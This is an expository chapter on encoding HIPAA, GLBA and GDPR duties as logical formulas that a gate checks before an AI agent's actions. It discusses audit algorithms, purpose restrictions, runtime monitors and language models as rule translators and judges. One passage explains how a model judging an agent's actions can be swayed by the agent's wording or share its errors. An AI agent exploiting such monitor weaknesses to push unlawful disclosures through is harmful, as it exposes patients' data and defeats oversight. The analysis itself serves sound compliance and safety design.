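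## How is a legal clause turned into something a machine can check?

Before a gate can enforce a duty on individual actions, someone has to write the duty as a formula and work out which parts a computer can evaluate. For HIPAA, computer scientists started from a philosophical theory of privacy because it already described privacy rules in a form close to logic.

### From a theory of privacy to a formula

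The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory of contextual integrity in 2004. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. *Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2013) attributes threats to privacy to inappropriate flows, and not mainly to exposure or people losing control of their data. Each social context, such as health care or banking, has its own norms about which flows are appropriate.

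According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), a privacy norm has five parameters: the person the information concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of data, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information may flow. In the cardiology referral, these are the patient, the clinic, the cardiologist, the medication list, and the condition that the cardiologist needs the list for treatment. If the clinic sent the same list to the patient's employer instead, it would break the norm.

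Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned part of the theory into logic. Their system has two kinds of norm. A positive norm permits a message *if* some condition holds, and a negative norm permits it *only if* some condition holds. A message is lawful when at least one positive norm and every negative norm is satisfied:

$$\text{lawful}(h,a) = \Big(\bigvee_i \varphi_i^{+}(h,a)\Big) \land \Big(\bigwedge_j \varphi_j^{-}(h,a)\Big)$$

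Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The left bracket is the permission test $c_{\text{perm}}$ in different notation, since an action needs only one permission. The action must also satisfy every negative norm, so a permission never overrides a restriction. For example, permission to send a cardiologist information for treatment does not cover psychotherapy notes.

In Nissenbaum's theory, a norm is legitimate only insofar as it supports the purposes and values of its context. A machine check leaves out this part of the theory because a computer can compare a message with a norm but cannot determine whether the norm is legitimate.

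Barth and colleagues' early work covered only a handful of HIPAA clauses. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) extended the logic from that work to express purposes, calendar deadlines and rules that refer to themselves. The paper uses the extended logic, PrivacyLFP, to write out 84 HIPAA clauses: 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions. Most are positive norms because HIPAA forbids every disclosure it does not list as permitted. The paper also encodes the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), the US financial privacy law, which has no explicit positive norms because it permits whatever it does not forbid.

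The 84 clauses cover only the sending of information. DeYoung and colleagues left out provisions that set general goals, such as developing security standards, and their model cannot represent the use of information inside an organisation. That is a serious gap for agents, because three of the six actions in the referral are reads. If the clinic runs the agent itself, those reads count as uses, and its engineers have to write the missing rules.

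### The psychotherapy notes clause, written out

The clause on psychotherapy notes, § 164.508(a)(2), is a good test because it contains a restriction, several exceptions, references to other sections and a term that HIPAA defines elsewhere. Let *t* be the type of data an action involves. In full, the clause is the negative norm

$$\varphi^{-}_{\text{notes}}(h,a) = \text{notes}(t) \Rightarrow \big(\text{auth}(h,a) \lor E_1 \lor E_2 \lor E_3 \lor E_4\big)$$

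If the data are psychotherapy notes, the clause requires a valid authorisation or an exception. For any other data, the formula is true and the clause has no effect. The exceptions are use for treatment by the therapist who wrote the notes ($E_1$), the clinic's own supervised training ($E_2$), its defence in a case the patient brings ($E_3$), and official disclosures ($E_4$). $E_4$ stands for five other provisions, which cover HHS investigations, disclosures required by law, oversight of the therapist who wrote the notes, coroners, and serious threats to safety.

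An exception to a negative norm is joined to it with "or", because it gives the clinic another way to comply. An exception to a positive norm is joined with "and", because it narrows the permission. For example, § 164.512(c) lets a clinic report suspected domestic violence, with the exception that it generally has to tell the victim.

The authorisation needs a formula of its own. Writing *m* for a document in the history and *q* for the patient,

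$$\text{auth}(h,a) = \exists m \in h:\ \text{from}(m,q) \land \text{covers}(m,a) \land \text{complete}(m) \land \neg\,\text{defective}(h,m)$$

where ∃ means "there exists" and ¬ means "not". The document must come from the patient or a personal representative. It must cover this information, this sender, this recipient and this purpose. "Complete" means that it has the contents § 164.508 prescribes, including notices such as the one on how to revoke it. "Defective" means that it has expired, that the patient has revoked it, that someone has combined it with another document in a way HIPAA forbids, or that the clinic knows a material statement in it to be false, among other faults.

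The clause then gives these results for the referral:

| Action | Notes? | Authorisation or exception | Passes the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the medication list | No | Not needed | Yes |
| Agent reads the notes, and the patient has signed nothing | Yes | None | No |
| Therapist who wrote the notes reads them for treatment | Yes | $E_1$ | Yes |
| Agent sends the notes to the cardiologist, whom a signed authorisation names | Yes | Authorisation | Yes |
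| Agent sends the notes to the insurer under the same authorisation | Yes | None, since it names a different recipient | No |

An action can pass this clause and still be unlawful. The medication list passes because the clause does not concern it, so the agent still needs a positive norm, in this case the one for treatment.

Small cases like these are worth running because formulas of this length easily go wrong. *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) prints the full encoding beside the legal text, and two mistakes are visible in this clause alone. In one, the formula omits HIPAA's requirement that the notes go to an oversight body only for oversight of the therapist who wrote them, so an agency auditing the hospital's bills could obtain them without authorisation.

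The other mistake is a missing "not". HIPAA restricts combining an authorisation with other documents, and the encoding counts a breach of this restriction as a defect. But the formula for a breach describes compliance, so the encoding treats an ordinary standalone authorisation as defective. With the definitions as printed, the fourth row of the table would fail even if the patient had filled in the form correctly. Testing that row would have exposed the error, whereas finding the dropped limit takes a case that involves an auditor.

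### Where two careful coders can differ

Some encodings differ because the legal text can be read in more than one way. Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram had already encoded parts of HIPAA for a medical messaging system, and DeYoung and colleagues compare that version with their own clause by clause. The two differ on § 164.506(c)(1), which lets a covered entity "use or disclose" PHI for its own treatment, payment or health care operations. Lam's version requires the message to stay inside the organisation, while DeYoung's requires only that the purpose be the organisation's own. DeYoung and colleagues write that they do not know which reading is correct.

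The choice matters when, for example, a clinic bills a car insurer after an accident. A car insurer is not a health plan under HIPAA, so the separate permission for the recipient's payment activities does not apply. This part of HIPAA permits the disclosure under DeYoung's reading but not under Lam's. HIPAA's definitions, which a coder working from the clause alone would not see, favour DeYoung's reading. They define a "disclosure" as a release outside the organisation, so a permission to disclose internally would cover nothing.

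The clause that permits disclosure for another provider's treatment raises a similar problem. DeYoung and colleagues add a condition, not stated in the regulation, that the recipient must already be one of the patient's providers, so that doctors cannot learn about strangers. In a referral, the cardiologist may never have met the patient. If the clinic's directory adds a doctor to the patient's care team only after a first appointment, the gate blocks the message that would lead to that appointment. The condition is a sensible safeguard, but for referrals to go through, the clinic has to count a named referral as the start of the relationship.

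Coders in 2010 also had no reason to consider whether an AI agent's use of notes counts as a "use by the originator". Suppose a therapist asks an agent to summarise the therapist's own notes before a session. If the agent is the therapist's tool, $E_1$ applies. If a vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the notes leave the clinic, and it is much less clear that the exception covers the transfer. The clause does not settle this, so a lawyer has to, and the clinic should record the answer beside the formula.

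The logic represents definitions as hierarchies. Psychotherapy notes are a type of PHI, a psychiatrist is a type of provider, and giving a blood test is a type of treatment. A rule about PHI then applies to the notes automatically. The hierarchy must be correct. If someone classifies appointment reminders as treatment and the marketing team sends offers as reminders, the gate will let the offers through even if every formula above is correct.

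Most cross-references are easy to encode because one formula can contain another, as $E_4$ does. They become difficult when a law refers to itself. Under GLBA, a company that received customer data from a bank may pass them on only if the bank could lawfully have sent them to the new recipient directly. The definition of a lawful message therefore contains the term "lawful message", and more than one set of messages can satisfy it. DeYoung and colleagues choose the largest such set, so that the formula forbids only what the law forbids. HIPAA has no clause of this kind.

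Writing out the GLBA clause also exposed a loophole. The clause limits how a company that received data from a bank can pass the data on, but the next company to receive the data can share it freely, so the protection ends after two steps. The paper includes a corrected version, but a gate has to enforce the law as it stands.

Legal coders have also used defeasible logic to handle overlapping and conflicting rules, and deontic logic to represent permissions and obligations, according to *Exploring Consequences of Privacy Policies with Narrative Generation via Answer Set Programming* (2022). The DAPRECO project, which encoded much of the GDPR, chose a logic that distinguishes obligations, permissions and definitions. Whichever logic coders use, they still have to decide how to classify the car insurer, the new cardiologist and the therapist's agent.

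### Which conditions can a computer decide?

A formula consists of small conditions, called atoms, such as "the recipient is a doctor" or "the purpose is treatment". *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) sorts the atoms in its HIPAA encoding into objective ones, which a program can check from records, and subjective ones, which a person must judge. Of the 881 atoms, 578 (about two thirds) were subjective.

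They estimate that modest design work would make 402 of the 578 atoms mechanical. Most of the work is standardisation. If every patient signs the same authorisation form, a lawyer can check once that it is in plain language and contains the required notices, and the gate only has to recognise the form. The design work would leave 176 atoms, a fifth of the total, for human judgement. A computer could then settle every atom in 17 of the 84 clauses, at least 80% of the atoms in another 24, and none in 6.

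These percentages overstate what the gate can do, because one undecided atom can leave a whole clause undecided. The permission to disclose for another provider's treatment has four atoms, and with standardised data a computer could settle all of them except the purpose. A program can reject the message if any of the other three is false, but it can't approve the message until someone settles the purpose. The percentages also give every clause equal weight, even though a clinic uses the treatment permission all day and may never use the one for military personnel.

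Even an "objective" check can depend on information the sender supplies. Garg and colleagues give examples in which the sender labels each message with its contents and purpose, and the program reads the labels. They note that the labels may be inaccurate. Asking an agent to declare its own purpose has the same weakness.

### Settling what the records settle

Garg and colleagues' algorithm, called *reduce*, does as much of the checking as the records allow and leaves the rest for a person. It gives every atom one of three values: true, false or unknown. Suppose the agent has drafted a free-text summary for the cardiologist, and the patient has signed nothing. The gate has to evaluate

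$$\big(\text{provider}(r) \land \text{treatment}(u)\big) \land \big(\neg\text{notes}(t) \lor \text{auth} \lor E_1 \lor E_2 \lor E_3 \lor E_4\big)$$

where *r* is the recipient and *u* the purpose. The algorithm looks up each atom. The directory lists the cardiologist as the patient's provider, so that atom is true. There is no authorisation, so "auth" is false. The agent did not write the notes, and suppose the clinic's records rule out training, a lawsuit and an official request, which makes all four exceptions false. The purpose is unknown. So is whether the summary contains material from the psychotherapy notes, because it is free text.

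The algorithm then simplifies. "True and X" becomes X, "false or X" becomes X, "false and X" becomes false, and "true or X" becomes true. What remains is

$$\text{treatment}(u) \land \neg\text{notes}(t)$$

The reviewer no longer has to read § 164.508 and only has to decide whether this message is for treatment and whether it is free of psychotherapy notes. If the patient had signed a suitable authorisation, the second bracket would have become true, leaving only the question about treatment.

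Real rules are harder to check because they begin with phrases like "for every message", and there are infinitely many possible messages. Each such phrase must therefore include a condition that limits it to cases the program can list from the log, such as "for every message the clinic has sent". The algorithm makes one copy of the rule for each matching case and keeps a general copy for cases that appear later. Of the 84 clauses, 81 fit this restriction directly. The other three require treating a larger piece of the formula as a single subjective atom.

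The paper proves that the algorithm always finishes, that the shorter formula contains only atoms the log leaves unknown, and that this formula gives the same answer as the original however the log grows. When more information arrives, the algorithm can run again on the shorter formula. It handles duties to do something later in the same way, because the future is unknown.

However, they designed it for auditors reviewing past logs. It can run as a monitor before each action only if the rules contain no subjective atoms or future duties and it has the complete past log. Few HIPAA clauses qualify. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), which counts this research among the field's early successes, accordingly describes automated enforcement of *parts* of these laws.

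For the remaining questions, DeYoung and colleagues recommend assuming that the unknown conditions hold, allowing the action and auditing it afterwards, because a doctor in an emergency can't wait for a reviewer. They estimate that 47 of the 84 clauses would need little or no audit effort per disclosure, and that many of the rest would need legal or medical experts. Auditing afterwards is reasonable for doctors, but it gives up the hard constraint, since an action can go ahead before anyone knows whether it complies. An agent preparing a routine referral can usually wait an hour for a person to answer two questions, so its gate can be stricter than the access rules for an emergency physician.

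### Why purpose is hard

Virtually every HIPAA clause that DeYoung and colleagues encoded refers to a purpose or belief. They also found nothing in HIPAA that settles how long a purpose lasts. For example, if a clinic sends records to a public health authority to control a disease, it is unclear whether the authority must use them only for that or whether the purpose applied only to the sending.

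*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the person does it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. The definition doesn't depend on whether the action advances the purpose, because a nosy employee may come across something useful by accident, and a doctor may order a test for diagnosis that reveals nothing.

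They model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It has states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a reward $R_u$ that measures how well the purpose *u* is being achieved. A plan π is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal plan has the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^{k} R_u(s_k, a_k)\Big]$$

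where γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. An auditor works out which plans are optimal for the permitted purpose, leaves out those with pointless steps, and compares them with the log. If none of them would have produced the logged actions, the auditor has evidence that the person was pursuing something else. If one of them would have, the result is inconclusive, because the same actions might also serve another purpose.

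For the referral, any good plan includes reading the medication list but not the report of an old skin biopsy, if that report cannot affect the cardiologist's work. Before opening the report, though, the agent may think there is a 1% chance that it mentions a heart drug. Reading it then has some expected value, and if the model has no penalty for looking, the optimal plan is to read everything. To avoid this, the model must include a penalty for each intrusion into the patient's privacy, and choosing the size of that penalty raises the minimum necessary problem again.

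The definition has two other weaknesses as a test for agents. First, somebody must specify the states, probabilities and rewards for a cardiology referral, which is a lot of work for one task. Second, language models do not plan optimally. An agent that opens the wrong document, realises and goes back has not followed an optimal plan, even though it was working on the referral throughout, so the test can't distinguish a mistake from a different purpose. This makes it more useful for choosing which sessions a person should review than for blocking single actions. A link to a referral order or a claim number therefore remains better evidence when deciding whether to allow an action.

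### Language models as translators

Writing formulas by hand is slow. *Privacy Checklist* (2024) argues that the early logical systems failed to scale because experts had to annotate every norm in complex legal documents. Language models could speed this up, since they can read the text and write the code.

*Compliance as a Trust Metric* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) describes a system that turns policy sentences into rules for checking hospital logs. A language model is given a policy sentence, a list of available predicates and a worked example, and writes a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language. An expert then checks the rule for logical errors, invented conditions and predicates that do not exist. The paper uses five rules, based on HIPAA's authorisation and minimum necessary requirements and on Articles 15, 17 and 18 of the GDPR.

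The paper reports that the system detected every violation in artificial hospital logs of 5,000 to 500,000 entries, 5% of which were planted violations. Because these violations broke the same five rules the system checks, the test measures how reliably the program applies its rules, not whether the rules match the law. The paper does not report how often the model's drafts needed correction, but it does state that translating legal text still takes experts considerable effort.

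The paper's rules show why a translation score would matter. One rule comes from the sentence that a doctor may read a patient's record only if the doctor is the patient's designated physician. The model translated the sentence faithfully, but it is a hospital policy, not a HIPAA requirement. It also applies only to doctors, so a receptionist who reads the same record does not violate it. Elsewhere the paper gives a similar rule in logical notation, under which anyone who reads a record must be the patient's doctor. That version would stop the receptionist, but also every nurse. Taken literally, it forbids everyone from reading records, because it uses "for every patient" where it needs "for the patient who owns the record".

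The GDPR rules simplify the law in ways that affect results. The access rule reports a violation after 30 days instead of one month and doesn't account for the possible extension. A request received on 1 February is normally due on 1 March, 28 days later, so the rule would miss a reply that was two days late. The erasure rule also uses 30 days, although Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay". It has no exception for records that national law requires the hospital to keep. Both rules assign the violation to the patient's doctor, but the GDPR places the duty on the controller.

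Prolog adds another risk because it treats anything it cannot prove as false. If a receptionist has not yet entered a patient's consent, Prolog reports a violation, which is at least cautious. But if a rule allows access unless the patient has revoked consent, and nobody has entered the revocation, Prolog treats the access as allowed. Garg and colleagues' third value avoids this, but only if someone marks the missing information as unknown.

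Better models will make fewer mistakes with quantifiers and missing conditions, and a second model can look for those mistakes, but someone will still have to decide what an ambiguous clause means. Translating a clause once, before deployment, lets a lawyer read the rule and engineers run it on test cases like the five above, and the rule will then behave the same way every time. If people actually do these checks, it doesn't matter much whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.

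### Language models as judges

A model can also decide the subjective atoms inside the gate while the agent runs. *GoldCoin* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who sends a patient's blood test results to another doctor. The case becomes a list of features: the roles of the sender, recipient and patient, the type of data, and the purpose (treatment planning). Those features match § 164.502(a)(1)(ii), which permits disclosures for treatment, so the answer is "permitted".

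Once the features are known, applying the legal rule is easy. Deciding that the purpose is treatment planning is harder, and a model would make that judgment in place of the person in Garg and colleagues' procedure. The message must also satisfy every negative norm, in addition to matching a permission. If the attachment had been a page of psychotherapy notes, the message would not have been allowed, even with the same sender, recipient and purpose.

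Let $c$ be the legal test and $\hat{c}$ the model's estimate of it. A gate that relies on the model guarantees that $\hat{c}(h,a) = 0$ for every action it allows, but not that $c(h,a) = 0$. Suppose 100 of an agent's 2,000 daily actions reach the model, 10 of these are unlawful, and the model catches 95% of the unlawful ones. The gate then allows an unlawful action every two days on average, or about 180 a year. Although the formula does not trade privacy against benefit, patients are no better off than under a soft limit set at that rate.

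Human reviewers make mistakes too, and a tired one may well catch fewer than 95%, so the case against relying on a model's verdict does not depend on people being more accurate. The model's errors are harder to fix than those of a written rule. When a rule lets something through, an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and add a test to keep it from happening again. A model has no such line, and a new prompt that fixes one case may change the answers to others. The verdict can also be swayed by the wording of the text being judged, which the agent wrote or copied from a chart. If the agent and the judge are the same model, they are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way.

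How much this matters depends on what the verdict can do. If the model can only add objections, the combined test is

$$c_{\text{gate}}(h,a) = \max\big(c_{\text{rules}}(h,a),\ \hat{c}(h,a)\big)$$

and the permitted set can only shrink. A model that searches the cardiologist's summary for traces of therapy sessions may then block some harmless letters, but it can't release anything that the written rules would have stopped. If the model's approval instead replaces the reviewer's answer to "is this for treatment?", the permitted set grows whenever the model is too generous, and the constraint on that term is only as hard as the model is accurate.

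## Which duties depend on earlier actions or on later ones?

A test on the present action can miss part of a duty even when every term in the clause has a clear answer, because some duties depend on what the agent did an hour ago and others on what the clinic will do next month. Which of these duties a gate can enforce depends largely on whether it can start actions as well as block them.

### What blocking alone can enforce

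Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a system's steps and stop it before a step that would break a policy. Such a monitor knows the past but not the future. It can therefore enforce a policy only if every violation shows up in some finite history and nothing that happens later can repair it. Computer scientists call these policies safety properties. Let σ be a complete run of the system, possibly endless, let $\sigma_{\le i}$ be its first *i* steps, and let *P* be the set of acceptable runs. Then *P* is a safety property if

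$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

Under this definition, every unacceptable run reaches a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable. The ban on opening psychotherapy notes without authorisation fits, because nothing the agent does afterwards undoes the reading.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks every message in the second state. The clinic's test that blocks outgoing messages once the agent has opened the notes works the same way. Several such monitors running side by side enforce all their policies, so a clinic can write its tests one at a time.

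This test is stricter than needed to keep the contents of the notes out of the summary. A summary reveals something from therapy if different notes would have led to a different summary, but a monitor has access only to the run that happened. Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce a ban on exactly those summaries, so designers have to use a stricter policy that also blocks harmless messages and, in the extreme case, allows nothing.

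To enforce most HIPAA rules, a monitor must remember more than two states, because the rules depend on earlier authorisations, agreements, objections and requests. XACML, a popular language for access rules, keeps almost no such history, according to *On XACML's Adequacy to Specify and to Enforce HIPAA*. Keeping it takes time and storage. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime* describes a compromise in which the monitor stores short summaries of the past where it can, and searches the whole log for rules that no summary covers, including several in HIPAA. The clinic also has to protect the stored history, because it contains a good deal of information about patients.

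A late reply violates a safety property, since the lateness shows up in a finite history and nothing later can repair it. But deadlines are harder to enforce, because a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Schneider notes that if the limit counted the system's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the system.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into a general condition. They distinguish actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor that only blocks actions can enforce a policy only if every violation occurs at an action it controls. For example, it can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three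 time units, because the violation occurs at a clock tick, which it cannot block. Basin and colleagues add that most systems can observe a change of role or permission but not prevent it. Similarly, a clinic's gate can observe but not prevent a patient revoking an authorisation or a nurse changing jobs.

### Duties to act

*Formally Ensuring the Permissibility of Obligations in Security and Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, 2013) cites a $1.3 million fine against Cignet Health Center in Maryland for violating HIPAA's patient access rule 41 times. The violations were failures to respond, which a gate that only blocks actions could not have prevented.

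Software can at least notice such failures. Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR* (2019), wrote parts of the GDPR in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular people and documents, to before and after, and to numbers of days. The right of access becomes

$$\text{request}(q) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,\,30\text{ days}]}\ \text{grant}(q)$$

where ◇ means "at some moment in this interval". Other formulas cover lawful processing, withdrawal of consent, notice when collecting data, erasure, restriction and objection. A program called MonPoly compares the formulas with a log and lists the violations.

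They tried this on 12,151 log entries from a foundation that gives grants in law and architecture, and found 17 violations. In eight cases, the foundation had kept applications that the applicants had withdrawn. In seven, it had received bank account numbers before approving the grant, when it had no legal ground to hold them. The other two were a payment with no recorded approval and a payment recorded after the case had closed. The log predates the GDPR, so the foundation was not breaking it.

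These results depend on how the researchers translated the log, which had no entries for consent. They counted "application received" as consent because applicants could not submit the form without ticking a box. A lawyer might doubt that a compulsory tick counts as freely given consent, but MonPoly cannot check whether it does.

MonPoly can report that a reply is late but cannot send the reply. In *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023), Hublet, Basin and Krstić built an enforcer for web applications. It can block some actions and cause others, but it can only observe the rest, such as a person's request.

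| GDPR provision | What the formula treats as a violation | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and consent (Articles 5(1)(b), 6, 7, 9) | Using data without current consent for that purpose or a claimed legal ground | Blocks the use |
| Restriction (Article 18) | Using data while the person's restriction is in force | Blocks the use |
| Objection (Article 21) | Using data after the person has objected to the claimed legal ground | Blocks the use |
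| Access and portability (Articles 15, 20) | Leaving a request unanswered at the chosen limit | Releases a copy |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Leaving a requested correction undone at the limit | Makes the correction |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Leaving data in place at the limit, or not telling other controllers who received them | Deletes the data and sends the notices |

To enforce a deadline, they rewrite the duty so that it refers only to the past. For a data item *u*, the erasure rule is

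$$\Box\,\neg\big(\neg\text{erase}(u)\ \mathcal{S}_{[i,\infty)}\ \text{request}(u)\big), \qquad i \le 30$$

Here □ means "always" and $\mathcal{S}$ means "since". The formula is violated whenever an erasure request is at least *i* days old and no erasure has followed. On day *i*, only an erasure can keep the formula true, so the enforcer carries one out. Under a second version of the rule, the enforcer erases the data as soon as the request arrives, which is closer to the GDPR's phrase "without undue delay". Garg and colleagues wrote HIPAA's access duty with two similar limits, requiring a reply within 30 days and at the earliest feasible time, which a person has to judge.

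Waiting until the last day is also technically risky. The 2023 enforcer computes its commands only when a new event arrives, so it could miss the deadline if nothing happens over a weekend. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) describes a model in which the enforcer can also act without waiting for an event. The paper distinguishes enforceable policies from *transparently* enforceable ones, which an enforcer can guarantee while intervening only when a violation would otherwise follow. An enforcer could satisfy a consent rule by blocking all use of data, so a clinic should ask for transparent enforcement.

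Hublet and colleagues tested the 2023 system on three small applications, including a health record manager that needed 25 lines of privacy-specific code. Requests took less than 75 milliseconds, except in stress tests that displayed every patient or every paper at once. The enforcer's decisions accounted for 70% to 90% of the time. Enforcement made requests take up to about ten times as long, but a clinician would hardly notice the delay.

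The system addresses provisions that appear in 66% of the violations on a public tracker of GDPR fines. According to the paper, this figure is a rough upper limit on the system's coverage. The main omissions are security of processing (22% of cases), data minimisation (10%) and storage limitation (9%). The system would not prevent every violation even of the provisions it includes, because it records the legal ground an application gives for using data but does not check whether that ground is valid.

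Storage limitation is missing because the GDPR doesn't specify a number of days. Arfelt and colleagues write it as "whoever collects data must eventually delete them", which no finite log can violate because the data might still be deleted later. A clinic can make the duty checkable by choosing a period, such as seven days for an agent's working copies, but it must then justify that choice. The paper's rule for data minimisation, "whoever collects data must eventually use them", has the same flaw and is also too strict, because it would forbid an airline from collecting emergency contacts that it hopes never to call.

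Mistakes in the formulas are more dangerous when an enforcer can cause actions. Neither specification includes the Article 17 exception for charts that hospitals must keep by law. Without it, an enforcer deletes the chart, whereas a monitor only raises a false alarm. The formula for objections also blocks every later use of the data, although the right to object applies only to processing under some legal bases and Article 21 lets a controller continue if it has compelling grounds. If a patient objected to the use of an allergy list, the enforcer could hide it from the doctor prescribing an antibiotic.

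Even a justified deletion can remove more than intended. In *Real-world Assessment of Policy-Protected OBDA* (2025), Baura and Calvanese give the example of deleting a patient's marital status from a hospital database, which may also remove the name if it is in the same row. Their alternative is to hide the data from all queries, which is easy to reverse but leaves the record in the database.

A cautious design for a clinic would let the enforcer cause only harmless steps, such as alerting the records office on day ten, and leave the release or deletion to a person. The clinic would then have a reliable reminder, but no guarantee that anyone acts on it.

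### Actions that make a later duty impossible

Suppose the agent stores a copy of the referral summary with a cloud vendor. The vendor has a contract, so the action passes the storage test. In March the patient asks the clinic to erase the copy, which the clinic no longer needs, and the clinic discovers that the vendor's backup system cannot delete single files. Because the vendor holds the copy on the clinic's behalf, the clinic has a duty to erase it but cannot, even though storing the copy passed every test at the time.

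Sending the summary to the cardiologist carries less of this risk, because the cardiologist is usually a separate controller. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the clinic generally has to tell such recipients when it erases data, and a system like the one built by Hublet and colleagues can send the notice automatically.

To avoid dead ends in general, a gate would have to look ahead. Chowdhury, Gampe and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy promises that can be kept*, use two definitions of compliance that Barth and colleagues had introduced. An action is weakly compliant if it meets every requirement about the present and the past. It is strongly compliant if there is also some future in which the organisation meets all its duties:

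$$\exists \sigma:\ h \cdot a \cdot \sigma \models P$$

This means that the history *h*, followed by the action *a* and some continuation σ, satisfies the whole policy *P*. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a program can check weak compliance but that strong compliance is undecidable in their policy language, so no program can give the right answer in every case.

They therefore examine the policy once instead of every action. If each weakly compliant action leaves an acceptable future open, the gate can safely work without looking ahead. Whether a policy has this property is also undecidable in general. Chowdhury proves this by constructing privacy rules under which a series of messages imitates the steps of a computer program. When the program reaches its final state, the rules create a duty that they also forbid anyone to fulfil. A general method for finding such duties would also determine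 whether any given program eventually stops, which no method can do.

HIPAA is much simpler than those artificial rules. Chowdhury encoded its 84 disclosure clauses as 76 rules and examined two duties: giving patients access to their records, and giving HHS access during a compliance investigation. For each duty, a program removed rules that could not affect it. Its analysis was so conservative that it kept 68 rules, but with a person's guidance it kept five. Chowdhury then proved that, for the HHS duty, a model with four people or organisations, three kinds of data and two purposes behaves like one with any number of each. This made the problem small enough for software to check. In Chowdhury's reading of HIPAA, an organisation that has followed the rules so far can always meet its duties without breaking another rule.

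The result uses simplified versions of both duties and assumes that an organisation can do anything the rules permit. It therefore excludes a contradiction in HIPAA, but a clinic may still be unable to comply in practice, for example because its vendor provides no delete function.

The simplest remedy for practical dead ends is to replace the future duty with a condition that must be met before the agent acts. For example, the agent may store a copy only with a vendor that the clinic has confirmed can delete single files. Like other stricter policies, this one has a drawback, because it excludes a vendor that wipes all its backups every month, even though a regulator might accept that practice.

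### Disclosures that add up

An agent sends a research company three files about the same patients, with the same study numbers in each. The January file contains postcodes, the February file birth dates and the March file sex. Many people share any one of these details, but often only one person has all three. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000, from the 1990 census, that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of people in the United States. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with the 2000 census and got 63%.

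A rough calculation shows why both figures are so high. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,400 combinations. If *n* people in a postcode area are spread evenly over *k* combinations, the chance that a given person shares theirs with nobody is about

$$e^{-n/k}$$

This is 84% for an area with 10,000 people and 60% for one with 30,000. Even 60% is far too high for a clinic to treat the three files as anonymous.

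According to McGraw (2013), HIPAA counts information as identifiable if there is a "reasonable basis to believe" that it can identify someone. A file containing only study numbers and sex would hardly meet that test on its own, but it might for a company that already has the first two files. The gate therefore needs a record of what each recipient has received. Let $F(h,r)$ be the fields about a patient that recipient *r* already holds. The test fails if

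$$F(h,r) \cup \text{fields}(a) \supseteq \{\text{postcode, birth date, sex}\}$$

It blocks the March file. This remedy is partly arbitrary because it withholds whichever field comes last, even if that field is the most useful. It also misses data sharing between recipients and can't account for what they get elsewhere, such as from voter lists.

Baura and Calvanese enforce privacy rules without keeping a history of queries. They wrote six rules against revealing certain combinations of data, including sex with address, and tested them with 17 queries on a de-identified dataset of intensive-care patients. Each rule suppressed the results of at least one query, with negligible delay. Under the rule on sex and address, the system reveals a patient's sex only if the database has no address for that patient, so earlier queries don't matter. In a real hospital, where nearly every patient has an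 address on file, this rule would hide almost everyone's sex. Cardiologists need to know a patient's sex because the normal range for some measurements on a heart tracing differs between men and women.

The paper presents this rule as a way to produce a "limited data set", a HIPAA category for purposes such as research. But HIPAA bans street addresses from such data whether or not the data include sex, and it allows sex, birth dates and five-digit postcodes together. HIPAA relies on the recipient's agreement not to identify anyone.

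For statistics about many patients, there is a more general remedy called differential privacy. A program adds random noise to each answer so that one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller ε gives more privacy and a less accurate answer. The losses add up at worst, so a gate can set a total budget *B* and block a query when

$$\sum_{\text{earlier queries}} \varepsilon_j + \varepsilon(a) > B$$

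Once researchers have used up the budget, they get no more answers from those data, however important the next question is. Someone also has to choose *B*, because neither HIPAA nor the GDPR specifies a value. The method doesn't help with the cardiology referral, because random changes to a medication list would be dangerous. For data about one patient, the clinic has to rely on field lists, records of earlier disclosures and contracts.

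### When one rule requires what another forbids

Doing nothing always passes a gate that tests only prohibitions. If the gate also tests duties to act, doing nothing can fail, and there can be cases where no option passes.

Suppose a patient asks for a copy of their record. It includes a note from their daughter, who told the clinic in confidence that the patient had stopped taking their heart medication. If the only actions available on the last day for a reply are waiting and releasing the full record, both are forbidden, because waiting breaks the access rule and releasing the record breaks the promise of confidentiality.

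Chowdhury includes an artificial conflict of this kind by adding to the HIPAA rules an invented duty to give parents their child's records on request. HIPAA forbids the disclosure when another law prohibits it. If a state prohibits it for a particular child, the invented duty requires the clinic to send the records while HIPAA forbids it. The conflict is obvious when the two rules are side by side, but much harder to spot among hundreds of tests.

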